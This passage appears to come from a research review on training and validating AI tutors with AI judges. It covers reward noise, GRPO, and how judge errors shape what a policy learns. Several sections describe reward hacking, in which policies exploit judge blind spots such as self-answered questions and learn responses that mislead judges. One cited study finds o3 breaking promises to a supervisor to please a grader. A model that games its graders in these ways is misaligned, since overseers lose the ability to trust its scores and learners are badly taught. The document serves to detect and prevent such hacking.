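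The final version ranked first for actionability in the competition. Compared with the same model trained on labels alone, it did better on actionability and mistake location, slightly worse on guidance, and much worse on mistake identification (macro F1 of 0.56 against 0.72). The reward depended on the label and the format, not on whether the reasons were sound. Roh and Bang say it is an open question whether the reasons reflect how the model decides.

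The table shows what each repair changed. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

| Repair | Measure of agreement with people | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting disputed clauses (Han and Kim) | Kendall's tau, news summaries | No detectable change |
| A rubric for each problem (*MMTutorBench*) | Correlation | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Training on labels (Qian and colleagues) | Kappa, content quality | 0.01 to 0.32 |
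| Training on labels (Roh and Bang) | Macro F1, actionability | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Training to write reasons (Roh and Bang) | Macro F1, actionability | 0.42 to 0.66 |

A stronger model may help more than training. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on MRBench labels, then compared it with Prometheus 2 and GPT-5 on the competition's test replies.

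| Criterion, macro F1 | Small trained model | GPT-5 | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Mistake location | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Providing guidance | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Actionability | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The small model did slightly better than GPT-5 on average and costs far less to run. But on guidance, GPT-5 beat both the small model and the best competition entry (0.58), even though it was not trained on the labels. The small model was also still too lenient after training, tending to answer "yes" too often.

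### What a trained judge inherits

A judge trained on educators' ratings learns their habits, including any blanket rule against giving answers, along with their expertise. The developer can't detect those habits by measuring agreement with the same educators, and so needs labels from a second group.

A trained judge may also fail on new material. Naeem and colleagues' model learned from single replies to middle-school maths mistakes, which prepares it poorly for judging an essay tutor. Qian and colleagues trained their judge on feedback from OpenAI and Google models, then also used it to score DeepSeek models, although their human labels included no DeepSeek feedback. A developer can test for this problem by leaving one subject or tutor out of the training data and measuring agreement on it separately. Carefully prompted judges can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues developed their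 prompts mainly with a Claude model, and found less over-scaffolding when they used the prompts with other models.

### When to ask a person

No repair removes every error, so some cases should go to an educator. Good candidates are cases where the verdict changes with the order of the replies or a panel's scores are far apart. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. This would suit requests where it is unclear whether the person wants a hint or the answer.

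A judge's stated confidence needs its own check. Jain and Rengarajan's small models settled about two-thirds of the development replies, with cut-offs meant to make those verdicts at least 95% correct. The rest were supposed to go to the larger judge. If the cut-offs had worked equally well on the test, and the small models had been right on half of the remaining third, their accuracy on guidance would have been about 80%, but it was 61%.

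Referral also takes time. If a judge refers a third of 1,000 replies and each takes two minutes to read, an educator needs about 11 hours. It makes sense to start with cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The educator should also read a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts, because otherwise no one would see its confident mistakes. The educator can use that sample to estimate the judge's error rate on confident verdicts, but the referred cases will make the judge look worse than it is overall.

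## What an agreement figure implies for a training reward

Suppose the developer trains a tutor with the judge from the 200-turn example, using a reward of 0 for each turn the judge flags as a leak and 1 for every other turn. The judge missed 16 of the 40 leaking turns, so a leaking turn earns 0.4 on average. It passed 144 of the 160 clean turns, so a clean turn earns 0.9. With a perfect judge, these averages would be 0 and 1. The judge's errors therefore halve the gap between clean and leaking turns, but training still pushes the tutor towards clean turns because they earn more.

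Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a general formula for pass/fail rewards:

average reward = (1 − a − r) × true reward + a

Here, a is the false acceptance rate, r is the share of good turns that the judge wrongly rejects, and the true reward is 1 for a good turn and 0 for a bad one. In the example, a is 0.4 and r is 0.1, so the average reward is 0.5 × true reward + 0.4.

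The factor in brackets is the gap. It equals kappa in this sample (0.50), but only because the judge and the educators flag the same number of turns. In the sample with 10 leaks, kappa fell to 0.29 while both error rates, and therefore the gap, stayed the same. The two error rates therefore predict the strength of a reward better than kappa does.

Only differences between rewards matter in training. Many of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several replies to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. Training then uses each reply's advantage:

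advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If a judge scores every reply half a point too high, the group average also rises by half a point and the advantages don't change. A uniformly lenient judge can therefore supply a good reward, even though it would be poor at deciding which tutors meet a minimum standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same fact to detect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors. A fixed bias can't widen the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge, so a growing gap suggests hacking.

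### The case for training on an imperfect judge

AI judges are cheap and apply the same rubric to every reply. They can also give so many verdicts that their random errors largely average out.

Suppose the judge in the example errs at random and scores one clean turn and one leaking turn. The leaking turn earns the higher reward only 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). The clean turn earns the higher reward 54% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Over 1,000 turns of each kind, the average reward for clean turns would nearly always be between 0.46 and 0.54 higher than the average for leaking turns.

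Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how bad random errors can get before GRPO fails. In their model, if the judge accepts good responses more often than bad ones, bad responses gradually disappear, and the errors only slow this down. If it accepts both equally often, the policy learns nothing, and if it accepts bad responses more often, the policy gets worse. The researchers found the same turning point when they trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards.

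This standard is easy to meet. Kappa is positive whenever a judge accepts good turns more often than bad ones, so on this analysis even a judge with a kappa of 0.05 would eventually train a good tutor if its errors were random.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches a less optimistic result than Rad and colleagues. In its analysis, a policy trained with random reward errors still improves on the starting model, but it settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, however long training lasts. The results may differ because Rad and colleagues' basic model omits the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, a penalty that a weaker reward is less able to outweigh.

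In practice, errors in the reward can have little effect on what a model learns. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, which they could check by running tests. With clean rewards, its score on separate problems (roughly the share of tests passed) rose from 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing all the test results for a random 20% of prompts lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing them for 30% lowered it by about two. The 95% interval for the 20% condition includes a loss of nearly three points.

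Reward errors in individual programs lowered scores more. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. An AI judge's random errors would probably resemble these more closely, since the judge usually scores each reply separately.

Plesner and colleagues generated new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they warn that their results don't cover persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with real AI judges, the model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the model's score on real tests peaked early and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. These were single runs, but random errors alone would probably not produce that pattern.

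### When the errors cluster

Now suppose the judge in the example misses mostly one kind of leak. Fifteen of the 40 leaking turns contain a question followed by its answer, the fault that Zhao and colleagues' judge sometimes credited as scaffolding. The example judge accepts 14 of the 15.

| Kind of turn | Turns | Judge accepts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 160 | 144 | 0.90 |
| Leak: asks a question, then answers it | 15 | 14 | 0.93 |
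| Leak: anything else | 25 | 2 | 0.08 |

The totals have not changed, so raw agreement is still 84%, kappa 0.50 and the false acceptance rate 40%. But the policy with the highest reward leaks in every turn. A tutor that always answered its own questions would now earn 0.93 per turn, and one that never leaked would earn 0.90.

Early results could still look encouraging. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of turn grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The other leaks soon disappear because they earn little, and the leakage rate falls from 20% to about 10%. It then rises as self-answered questions slowly displace clean turns. The rise to 50% takes about sixteen times as long as the fall. A real training run might end well before that, or a penalty for drifting might keep the rise small.

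The developer can't tell from this sample whether the rise would happen at all. The judge accepted 14 of 15 self-answered questions, so the 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from about 70% to 99%, and such questions might receive more or less reward than clean turns. Even with 200 such questions, the interval would be about seven points wide.

Knowing the judge's overall error rates doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues propose correcting each reward by inverting their formula, that is, subtracting a and dividing by (1 − a − r). In the example, a pass becomes worth 1.2 and a fail −0.8, and the averages for clean and leaking turns return to 1 and 0. Corrections based on this approach improved training on maths problems. But the formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any bad response. The researchers report that their corrections still helped when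 they broke this assumption, but subtracting and dividing can't change which of two averages is higher. Self-answered questions would earn a corrected average of 1.07, still more than clean turns.

A developer reviewing a judge's errors should therefore check which ones the policy can trigger at will. A tutor can answer its own question in any lesson, but it has much less control over whether a pupil misreads a problem in a way that causes the judge to make an error, as in the dessert problem. A judge that often misinterprets pupils may be safer to train on than one that agrees with teachers more often but reliably accepts self-answered questions.

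Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with deliberately biased judges. They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular layout, and trained a small model on the biased scores. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers, perhaps because training reinforced the two together. Its use of the feature then grew quickly, except for the layout, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Self-answered questions are easy to write and probably common in otherwise good tutoring, so a policy might find and exploit them quickly.

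### Which faults a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this idea into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They call it a fault's exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces the fault × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the 200 turns come from the tutor that the developer is about to train. Self-answered questions occur in 7.5% of turns and the judge accepts 93% of them, so their exposure is 7%. Other leaks occur in 12.5% of turns and the judge accepts 8% of them, so their exposure is 1%. Training would therefore reward about seven self-answered questions and one other leak per 100 turns. A fault that the judge always accepts but the tutor produces only once in 10,000 turns has an exposure of 0.01%, and a short training run may never reinforce it.

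The researchers tested the measure on maths problems, using AI judges that compared a small model's answers to reference answers. They studied 14 types of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. The model almost never produced these unprompted, so the researchers added them at different rates to the data for an earlier stage of training.

The model later exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the fault with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that fault in 6 runs, and the model's own rate of producing each fault predicted it in only 2.

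Higher accuracy did not prevent the model from exploiting a judge. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 on the model's answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run. The more accurate judge accepted one of the planted faults on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge. Ordinary answers rarely contain such faults, so accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge would handle the faults.

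All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, and the formula for advantage may explain why. If the judge accepts only one reply out of eight, that reply gets seven times the advantage of each accepted reply when the judge accepts seven. On a hard problem, the faulty reply may be the only one the judge accepts. The equivalent in tutoring would be moments the policy usually handles badly, perhaps including those when a pupil is ready for a harder push.

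A persistent blind spot may do little harm on easier problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked at programming tests that wrongly pass some faulty programs. Models trained on these tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the comparison models, but the difference on held-out problems was only 0.20 points. Training rewarded only faulty programs in 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program. In the other groups, correct programs earned the same reward as accepted faulty ones, so the reward did not favour faulty code. A tutor that usually produces some clean turns alongside its self-answered questions would be similarly protected.

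Exposure predicts only which fault appears first. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the first fault later gave way to one that the judge accepted even more often. A developer should therefore also look at faults with a very high acceptance rate, even if the policy doesn't produce them often.

The experiments used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and judges of mathematics, not of teaching. Unless the faults were planted, they were too rare for the model to exploit in 300 training steps. Tutors probably answer their own questions often enough for a model to exploit that fault without planting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports the general idea with different evidence. It reports that predictions of how behaviours would change during training were more accurate when they combined how common each behaviour was beforehand with how much reward it earned relative to other responses.

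### Judge accuracy and training results

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its usefulness in training. One reason is that accuracy usually measures only whether the better response scores higher, not by how much.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models whose scores were further apart. A judge that gave almost every lesson activity full marks, as the one in Wang, Xiao and colleagues' study did on two criteria, would cause the same problem. It might rarely be wrong about a good tutor's replies, but the tutor would learn little from its scores.

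Accuracy still matters in longer training runs, where an inaccurate reward model made the policy's real quality level off sooner and sometimes fall. Measured accuracy also depends on whose responses are tested. Among the five reward models the researchers trained, the most accurate on other models' responses (76%) was the least accurate on the policy's own (59%). Reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. High agreement on MRBench, or on an older tutor's replies, could similarly mislead a developer about how accurately a judge would score the tutor being trained.

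Two judges with similar agreement figures can also produce very different policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained some judges to reason before scoring and others to score immediately, using a stronger AI judge's scores as the reference. This training greatly narrowed the gap between the two types in agreement with the reference judge. But policies trained with the immediate scorers soon began to score higher with their own judge and lower with the reference judge.

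Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with the reference judge, but some did so by learning to write responses that misled it. Such responses also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the reference judge would have rewarded these responses.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the closest parallel to a pedagogy rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge deciding whether each answer met a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger AI models checked the judge's decisions. The medical results were:

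| | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Policy's score on a separate medical benchmark | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

The stronger judge was clearly better to train on. Its agreement was nine points higher, and that was enough for the policy trained on it to keep improving while the policy trained on the weaker judge got worse. The second row would be hard to predict from the first. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's answers, but by the end of training, the policy had not actually met most of the criteria it newly appeared to meet.

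About a third of the wrong credits were for criteria with several parts, when the response met only some of them. "Asks a question and leaves the pupil to answer it" is a criterion of this type, and a judge that checked only the first half would credit every response that asks a question and then answers it. Splitting it into two criteria might help, provided the policy couldn't earn most of the reward from the first one. Both judges made the same types of error in similar proportions, so a panel of AI judges might not catch these errors.

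Even training with the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers, because the rubric was incomplete. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78% when it judged overall quality without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, with little for things it should avoid.

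Seven of the eight MRBench criteria also describe qualities a reply should have. A policy trained on them could add hints, encouragement and next steps until the pupil had nothing left to work out, even if the judge scored every criterion just as the educators would. The size of this effect is uncertain because Mahmoud and colleagues' overall ratings came from AI models and each set-up had only one training run.

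### Policies that learn what the judge rewards

A capable policy may not have to find each of its judge's faults separately if it can work out what the judge rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to act on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

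The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
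|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after the first set, so the first set did not make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished. The models also tended to follow the grader's supposed preference more as training went on when choosing between coding styles, where neither option was better.

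These results come from coding tasks, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on a tutor. If a tutor learned to follow its judge in this way, ordinary validation would have trouble detecting it. In cases where the judge and educators agreed, the tutor would teach as well as one that had learned to respond to the pupil. More training on such cases wouldn't remove the habit, because both tutors would earn the same reward.

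The difference would appear when the judge's scoring conflicted with the user's preferences. If the judge had always rewarded hints during training, the tutor might give a hint even when the carpenter asked for just the number.

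## Training against pedagogical scores and asking educators again

Researchers have already trained several AI tutors against AI judges and other automatic scores of teaching. The scores usually rise because the training optimizes for them. Someone who knows about teaching has to read the trained tutor's replies to find out whether the teaching also improved, and some of the studies skipped this step.

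### A tutor trained with a simulated student

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths tutor without collecting any human ratings. The tutor talks to another language model that plays a student, about a problem that this student model solves between 1% and 60% of the time. When the conversation ends, the student model answers the problem eight times, and an AI judge reads the whole conversation. One prompt asks the judge whether the tutor gave away too much. Another asks whether the tutor's messages were brief and natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge answers each prompt twice, and a single rejection counts against the tutor:

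reward = s + (p − 1) × λ

Here, s is the share of the eight answers that are correct, p is 1 if the judge accepted the conversation every time and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose λ is 0.75. A tutor that states the answer might get the student to 8 correct answers out of 8, for a reward of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A tutor that gives hints and passes every check gets a reward of 0.5 if the student then gets 4 out of 8. But on a problem so hard that the student gets only 1 out of 8 after the hints, the reward is 0.125, which is less than the 0.25 for stating the answer. Every accepted conversation gets a higher reward than every rejected one only if λ is above 1.

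| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate, in points | Conversations that leaked the solution | Score from MathTutorBench's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

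Without a penalty, the tutor learned to leak the solution, because the student model could see the conversation when it answered and could copy from it. With a penalty of 0.75 or 1.5, the tutor leaked far less than before training, according to a judge from a different model family. The last column is harder to interpret, because that reward model seems to score almost any question higher than an explanation.

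No educators rated the trained tutor, and no real students used it. One conversation that the paper presents as good guidance has problems that a maths teacher would probably have noticed. In the maths problem, someone presses the square root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 has the student work out 9 squared, says that 81 is the correct answer, adds "we're not giving the answer away", and then asks the student for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor congratulates them.

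Neither judge prompt included a check on whether the tutor's statements were true. The solve rate should discourage false statements, but only when they lead the student to a wrong final answer. When Petukhova and colleagues later tested this tutor on other problems, GPT-5 judged only 39.8% of its replies factually correct. They did not test the model it was trained from, so the training may not have caused the low accuracy.

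*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) changes the reward in a way that would address both problems. It rewards a tutor for the student's learning gain, but only if an AI judge finds that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution. Handing over the solution includes leaving the student only trivial work, which would cover the tutor who asks for 2 times 3 and then 6 divided by 2. Unlike a penalty, this condition can't be outweighed by the student's success, though it still depends on the judge noticing the fault.

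### Later tutors and who rated them

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children, called HeuristicEdu. Its reward has three parts:

reward = 0.4 × cognitive lift + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness

An AI judge measures cognitive lift by comparing how demanding the child's question and the tutor's reply are on a six-level scale from remembering to creating. A detector measures engagement from features such as rhetorical questions and analogies. Directness is the share of the topic's key terms that the tutor introduces before the child does.

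The researchers tested the tutor on 30 questions with a simulated child. The version trained with the full reward leaked a key term on 7 questions (23.3%), compared with 4 (13.3%) for a version trained without the directness penalty. The researchers conclude that a penalty for leaking can backfire in training, but a difference of three questions could easily be chance. No educators rated either version.

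In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge that scores complete conversations on eight qualities, including leakage, adaptivity and emotional support. Averaging the scores directly would let those that vary most dominate the training, so the researchers calculated the advantage for each quality separately and then averaged the advantages. Training raised the average score from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 69.1 to 84.2. The largest rise, from 37.0 to 82.6, was for getting students to reflect on their own thinking. That gain is probably the first one teachers should check, because a tutor could learn to ask "How did you work that out?" whether or not the question helps. The researchers also had teachers make blind comparisons, and they report that human evaluation confirmed that PEARL did better than other open tutoring systems.

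Petukhova and colleagues had people compare versions of their tutor from different stages of training, though these raters were students and professors of language technology. The tutor first learned to imitate tutoring conversations, and the raters preferred it to the untrained model in 67.6% of comparisons. It then learned from pairs of better and worse replies written by AI models. The raters preferred the final version to the intermediate one in only 35.3% of comparisons, although its share of factually correct replies had risen from 59.7% to 70.1%. They could also call a tie, so this doesn't mean that they usually preferred the intermediate version. Most of the improvement that the raters could see came from the first stage.

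*StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors on the quality of the move a simulated student played after reading the tutor's advice. Human experts rated a tutor trained with a purpose-built simulator higher on all three measures than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The training method was the same, so the difference in teaching quality came from the simulated student.

| Study | What supplied the training signal | Who rated the trained tutor |
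|---|---|---|
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | A simulated student's answers and an AI judge | Nobody |
| Wang, Song and colleagues | An AI judge, a detector and a list of key terms | Nobody |
| Chang and colleagues | An AI judge of eight qualities | Teachers |
| Petukhova and colleagues | Tutoring conversations and AI-written pairs of replies | 10 language technology students and professors |
| *StudentSim* | A simulated student's chess moves | Experts |

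### A higher score and lower ratings

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz had the same educators rate a model's lesson plans before and after training, and the ratings fell. Their study used a fixed formula instead of an AI judge, and supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate examples) instead of reinforcement learning. The result is still a useful warning because the formula came from well-known theories of learning and seemed reasonable.

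The formula, called the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, scores a plan of five activities for one learner. For each activity, the tutor makes five choices, such as how much support to give, from four options each. Tables written in advance give each option a score from −1 to +1 for a learner of that kind. The index is the average over all 25 choices. For a novice working with guidance, the support options score as follows:

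| Support | Score for a guided setting | Score for a novice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive guidance | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Complementary support | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Facilitative coaching | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Autonomy-supportive | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

A teacher might withdraw support as the learner improves, giving complementary support for the first two activities, coaching for the next two, and autonomy-supportive work for the last. That plan averages (0.75 + 0.75 + 0 + 0 − 0.75) / 5 = 0.15, while giving complementary support all five times scores 0.75. The index gives a lower score to gradual withdrawal, even though this is what makes support count as scaffolding.

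The same thing happens with any score of this form:

score = (1/n) × Σ s(xₜ, c)

Here xₜ is the choice made for activity t, c describes the learner, and s is the score for that choice. If x* is the option with the highest score for this learner, no term in the sum can be larger than s(x*, c), so the average can't be larger either. Choosing x* every time reaches that limit, and replacing it even once with a lower-scoring option lowers the average. More accurate tables would not change this, because the score doesn't compare an activity with the ones before it, and c stays the same even though the learner is expected to learn.

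The researchers built training examples from 589 cases by selecting the option that scored best on the index for every choice, so each example used the same five choices in all five activities. They added short descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate the examples. The educators then rated the fine-tuned model's plans for the 30 cases on which the original tutor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored lowest.

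| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 30 retrained cases | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Educators' average rating out of 5, same cases | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' average rating, 8 unchanged plans | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The unchanged plans show that the educators had not simply become stricter. The switch from Gemini to Qwen is also an unlikely cause, because Qwen's plans before fine-tuning had almost the same index as Gemini's on these cases (0.06 and 0.05) and varied about as much. But no educator rated those plans, so this comparison uses only automatic measures.

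The fine-tuned model also repeated its choices throughout the plan in all 200 new cases. For one of the five choices, the type of task, it gave all 200 learners the same option. Its score on that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index, which is meant to measure adaptation, still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because gains on the other four choices outweighed the loss.

### How much of the fall came from repetition

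The educators noticed the repetition. When asked for a plan's weakest aspect, they mentioned monotony in 19% to 25% of their comments on the retrained plans and at most 3% of those on the originals. Educators who mentioned it gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who didn't.

But 3.2 is also far below the original 4.46, so something else, such as the stock phrases, may have bothered the educators. The original descriptions often referred to the learner's situation, and 21% of their words also appeared in the case description, compared with 3% in the retrained plans. The educators had to name a single weakest aspect, so some may have disliked the repetition but written about something else. The study can't separate the two causes, but a repeat could, by keeping the retrained choices and having the model write its own descriptions for them.

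### Whether a valid measure can be unsafe to train on

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity", meaning that a score can describe existing teaching accurately and still be a bad training target. The argument is sound because researchers validate a score on the replies or plans that tutors already produce, and few of those repeat one option five times. Training can then push the tutor towards outputs on which nobody has checked the score.

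Their experiment is weaker evidence for this because it doesn't show that the index was valid to begin with. Before training, the index had no detectable correlation with the educators' ratings (−0.15), and the educators rated the eight highest-scoring plans no better than the 30 lowest-scoring ones. They gave nearly every plan a 4 or 5, so the comparison was unlikely to detect agreement even if the index was valid. The study shows that a score based on respected theories can rise while educators' ratings fall. Showing that this can also happen with a valid score would require a score that matched educators' ratings before training.

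The researchers also trained the model to repeat itself by giving it only repetitive examples. In reinforcement learning, a policy would have to discover repetition through trial and error. It might well do so, because each additional use of the best option raises the score a little. A short training run or a penalty for drifting from the starting model could keep it from becoming fully repetitive.

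The researchers say their index has the same form as rubrics now used to train tutors, citing Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues as an example. But the judge in that study reads a whole conversation and gives one verdict, so the derivation doesn't apply there. It does apply when a judge scores each turn without regard to earlier ones and the developer averages the scores. Such a judge might give full marks to "What do you think the next step is?" every time the tutor asks it.

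Accounting for the learner's progress in the score helps only partly. When the researchers rescored the plans as if the learner had advanced from one activity to the next, repetition was usually no longer the best strategy. The retrained plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the plans that the educators preferred still did not score higher.

### Before training

A simple precaution from this study is to work out what a perfect-scoring reply looks like before training on the score. If the reward is a formula, this takes a few minutes. Under HeuristicEdu's reward, for example, the highest-scoring reply to "Why is the sky blue?" asks the child to create something, sounds exciting and avoids the key terms. "Imagine you could paint the biggest sky in the universe! What colour would you invent?" would probably score close to the maximum, but it teaches nothing about light.

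An AI judge has no formula to inspect, so the developer has to search for replies that it scores highly. One way is to sample a few hundred conversations from the untrained tutor and have educators read the 20 that the judge scored highest. Another is to give a strong model the rubric and ask it to write replies that would get full marks with as little teaching as possible. The developer should start with faults that the tutor already produces and the judge usually accepts, because training is likely to reinforce those first. If educators dislike the top-scoring conversations, the developer should revise the reward before training starts.

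This is also the time to set up rule-based checks for leaks. For the pupil adding 1/2 and 1/3, a program can search the tutor's turns for "5/6", "five sixths" and "sixths", ignoring any term the pupil has already used, as HeuristicEdu's check does. Such a rule gives the same result however encouraging the tutor sounds, but it misses every leak that nobody anticipated. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, revised a set of rules until they caught every leak in one collection of test cases. On a fresh collection, with the answers encoded in other ways, the same rules caught none. Rules are therefore useful for flagging leaks alongside the judge, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the tutor leaked nothing.

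### During training

The developer should keep some measures out of the reward, because a measure that training doesn't target is more likely to stay informative. Useful ones include the rule-based leak rate, reply length, how often the tutor repeats a question, and the score from a judge of a different model family. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small AI judge learned to pad its replies, ask needless questions and repeat earlier turns word for word. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge not used in training. Adding a measure of length to the reward led to new tricks.

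Relying on one outside measure is risky too. Petukhova and colleagues also trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, and learning from pairs of replies reduced its share of factually correct replies from 84.4% to 66.7%. A small judge model scored the correct replies and found none that failed outright on any of four teaching criteria, but GPT-5 found that 31% of the same replies failed to identify the student's mistake.

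It is easier to stop a run if the developer has decided in advance what would justify stopping it. The thresholds below are only examples, and a developer could choose stricter ones:

| Measure | Pause training if |
|---|---|
| Educators' choices between the starting and current tutor | They choose the current tutor in fewer than half of the cases where they have a preference |
| Judge's score compared with an outside judge's | The gap grows at two checks in a row |
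| Each criterion scored separately | Any of them falls clearly below its starting level |
| Rule-based leak rate | It rises above its starting level |
| Repeated questions | They become twice as common |

In Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's study, looking at each criterion separately would have revealed the loss that the average hid. They also suggest testing adaptation directly by changing one fact about the learner and seeing whether the tutor's decision changes. A tutor that responds the same way to a beginner and to a pupil who has nearly finished the problem is not adapting, even if its score is high.

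### Asking educators about the trained tutor

A judge's agreement with educators before training is weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards, because training optimizes the tutor to score well with that judge. The educators therefore need to rate new replies from the trained tutor. Replies that the judge accepted are the most informative to label, since training rewarded them. In the example used throughout, the judge accepted 160 turns and the educators rejected 16 of these, or 10%. Suppose educators label 100 accepted turns from the starting tutor and 100 from the trained one, and reject 10 of the first and 30 of the second. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 9 to 31 percentage points, which is clear evidence that the tutor has learned to exploit the judge. At two minutes a turn, labeling all 200 turns takes one educator less than seven hours.

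This check would miss a tutor whose turns are fine individually but repetitive or badly paced together, so educators should also compare whole conversations. Conversations from the starting and trained tutors are best mixed in a single batch, without saying which is which, so that any shift in the educators' standards affects both tutors equally. The batch should also include some poor conversations, or the educators may give everything a high score.

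If the educators find a fault, the developer can correct the judge and retrain the tutor from its starting version. The corrected judge then needs another check on material that played no part in the correction, because it may agree with people less often on new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge of software tasks that was tuned on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 cases, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

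### What pupils can do without the tutor

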